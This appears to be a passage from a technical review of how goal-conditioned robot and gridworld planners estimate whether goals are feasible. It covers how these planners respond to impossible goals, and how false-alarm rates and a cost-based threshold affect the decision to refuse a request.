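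The best mixture of training targets depended on the kind of infeasibility. For Skipper, states from other episodes helped most in SwordShieldMonster, while the generator's proposals helped most in RandDistShift, where the only infeasible targets are permanently infeasible. Designers of a household robot would therefore have to anticipate the kinds of impossible goals users might give it. Training on states that can no longer be reached, such as the egg being unbroken, might not teach the evaluator to reject a goal that was never possible, such as a floating mug.

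Using the evaluator in a latent-distance planner would also require a looser definition of when a state matches the target. In the main gridworld experiments, a state either matches exactly or doesn't, but two camera frames are almost never identical, so the designer has to decide how similar they must be. A criterion that is too strict would never produce a zero, even for feasible targets, and one that is too loose would count the cracked egg as whole. For DreamerV2, an agent that works from images, Zhao and colleagues outline a match test that combines the similarity of the states with the agent's predictions about them, but they lacked the computing power to obtain full results.

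The estimate also depends on the agent's policy. A robot that always drops the mug would get the same estimate for putting a mug on the shelf as one whose arm is too short. This may be what the user wants when deciding whether the robot should try now, but not when deciding whether the task is impossible.

### What the planner does with a low estimate

An estimate prevents harm only if the planner responds to it sensibly. Graph Anchors follows routes through a graph of recorded frames, so the lack of a route to the goal is a clear sign of trouble. Sakib and colleagues specify that the planner then aims straight at the goal's embedding, just as it does when the goal is only a few moves away. It therefore falls back on the whole-image distance that the graph was meant to replace.

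The graph can also contain a misleading route. The planner first matches the goal image to the most similar recorded frame, however poor the match. For the floating mug, that might be a frame with the mug on the shelf. The planner would follow the route to that frame, then aim for the impossible image once it was within a few moves of the frame. The links between similar frames from different recordings also run in both directions. If a whole egg and a broken one look similar enough, the graph could contain a link from the broken egg to the whole one. In the maze, though, Sakib and colleagues checked all 994,834 of these links and found none that crossed a wall.

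| Method | Sign that a goal is out of reach | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Graph Anchors | no route in the graph | aims straight at the goal |
| Zhao and colleagues' evaluator, with Dyna | less than a 5% chance of reaching an imagined next state in one step | ignores the imagined step |
| Zhao and colleagues' evaluator, with subgoal planners | low estimated feasibility | proposes other subgoals or explores more randomly |
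| SUN | a low value, or a falling one | picks another goal |

These responses suit the methods' purposes. An agent in a simulator loses little by exploring at random after it rejects a subgoal, and SUN's agent has no user waiting for a particular result. But a robot arm next to a wine glass shouldn't respond to an impossible request by moving at random. In SwordShieldMonster, there is always a feasible path to success, so the evaluator only had to reject subgoals, never the task itself.

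If a robot estimates that it can't reach the user's final goal, it needs a response, such as holding still and asking for another photograph. It would have to make this estimate before the search, or at least before the first movement, since a throw takes only a step or two.

### False alarms and the choice of threshold

A robot that refuses too often is of little use, so the rate of false alarms matters as much as the rate of detection. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 requests are infeasible, and that an evaluator flags 90% of those and 5% of the feasible ones. It would flag 45 infeasible requests and about 48 feasible ones, so more than half of the refusals would be mistakes despite the modest error rates. Asking the user is less disruptive than refusing, but a user who receives mostly needless questions may start to approve everything.

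The right threshold depends on what an attempt could damage. Let $p$ be the probability that the goal is reachable, $b$ the benefit of success, and $h$ the expected harm from attempting an infeasible goal. If success does no harm, the robot should try when

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,h, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{h}{b+h}$$

The 5% threshold in the Dyna experiments would be right if the expected harm were about a nineteenth of the benefit. That ratio is reasonable when the threshold decides whether to ignore an imagined step. If the expected harm were nine times the benefit, as it might be with a mug of acid, the threshold would be 90%. A higher threshold also rejects more feasible goals, so false alarms would be most common when the expected harm is largest relative to the benefit. The formula requires a probability, which the evaluator's histogram provides if it is accurate. A discounted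 value is not a substitute, because it also falls when a goal is reachable but takes a long time to reach.

Changes in the environment can cause errors that better training on old recordings can't remove. If the recordings show people walking through an open door, a learned distance or a graph will include that route. If the door is later locked, the estimate changes only if the network detects the difference in the current image and has learned that a locked door blocks the route. The open-and-closed-door test suggested earlier for planners could measure this too, if researchers counted refusals. For goals beyond the door, refusals with the door open are false alarms, and attempts with it locked are missed detections. The test should also include goals on the agent's own side of the door, because otherwise an evaluator could get a perfect score by refusing every goal whenever the door was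 locked.
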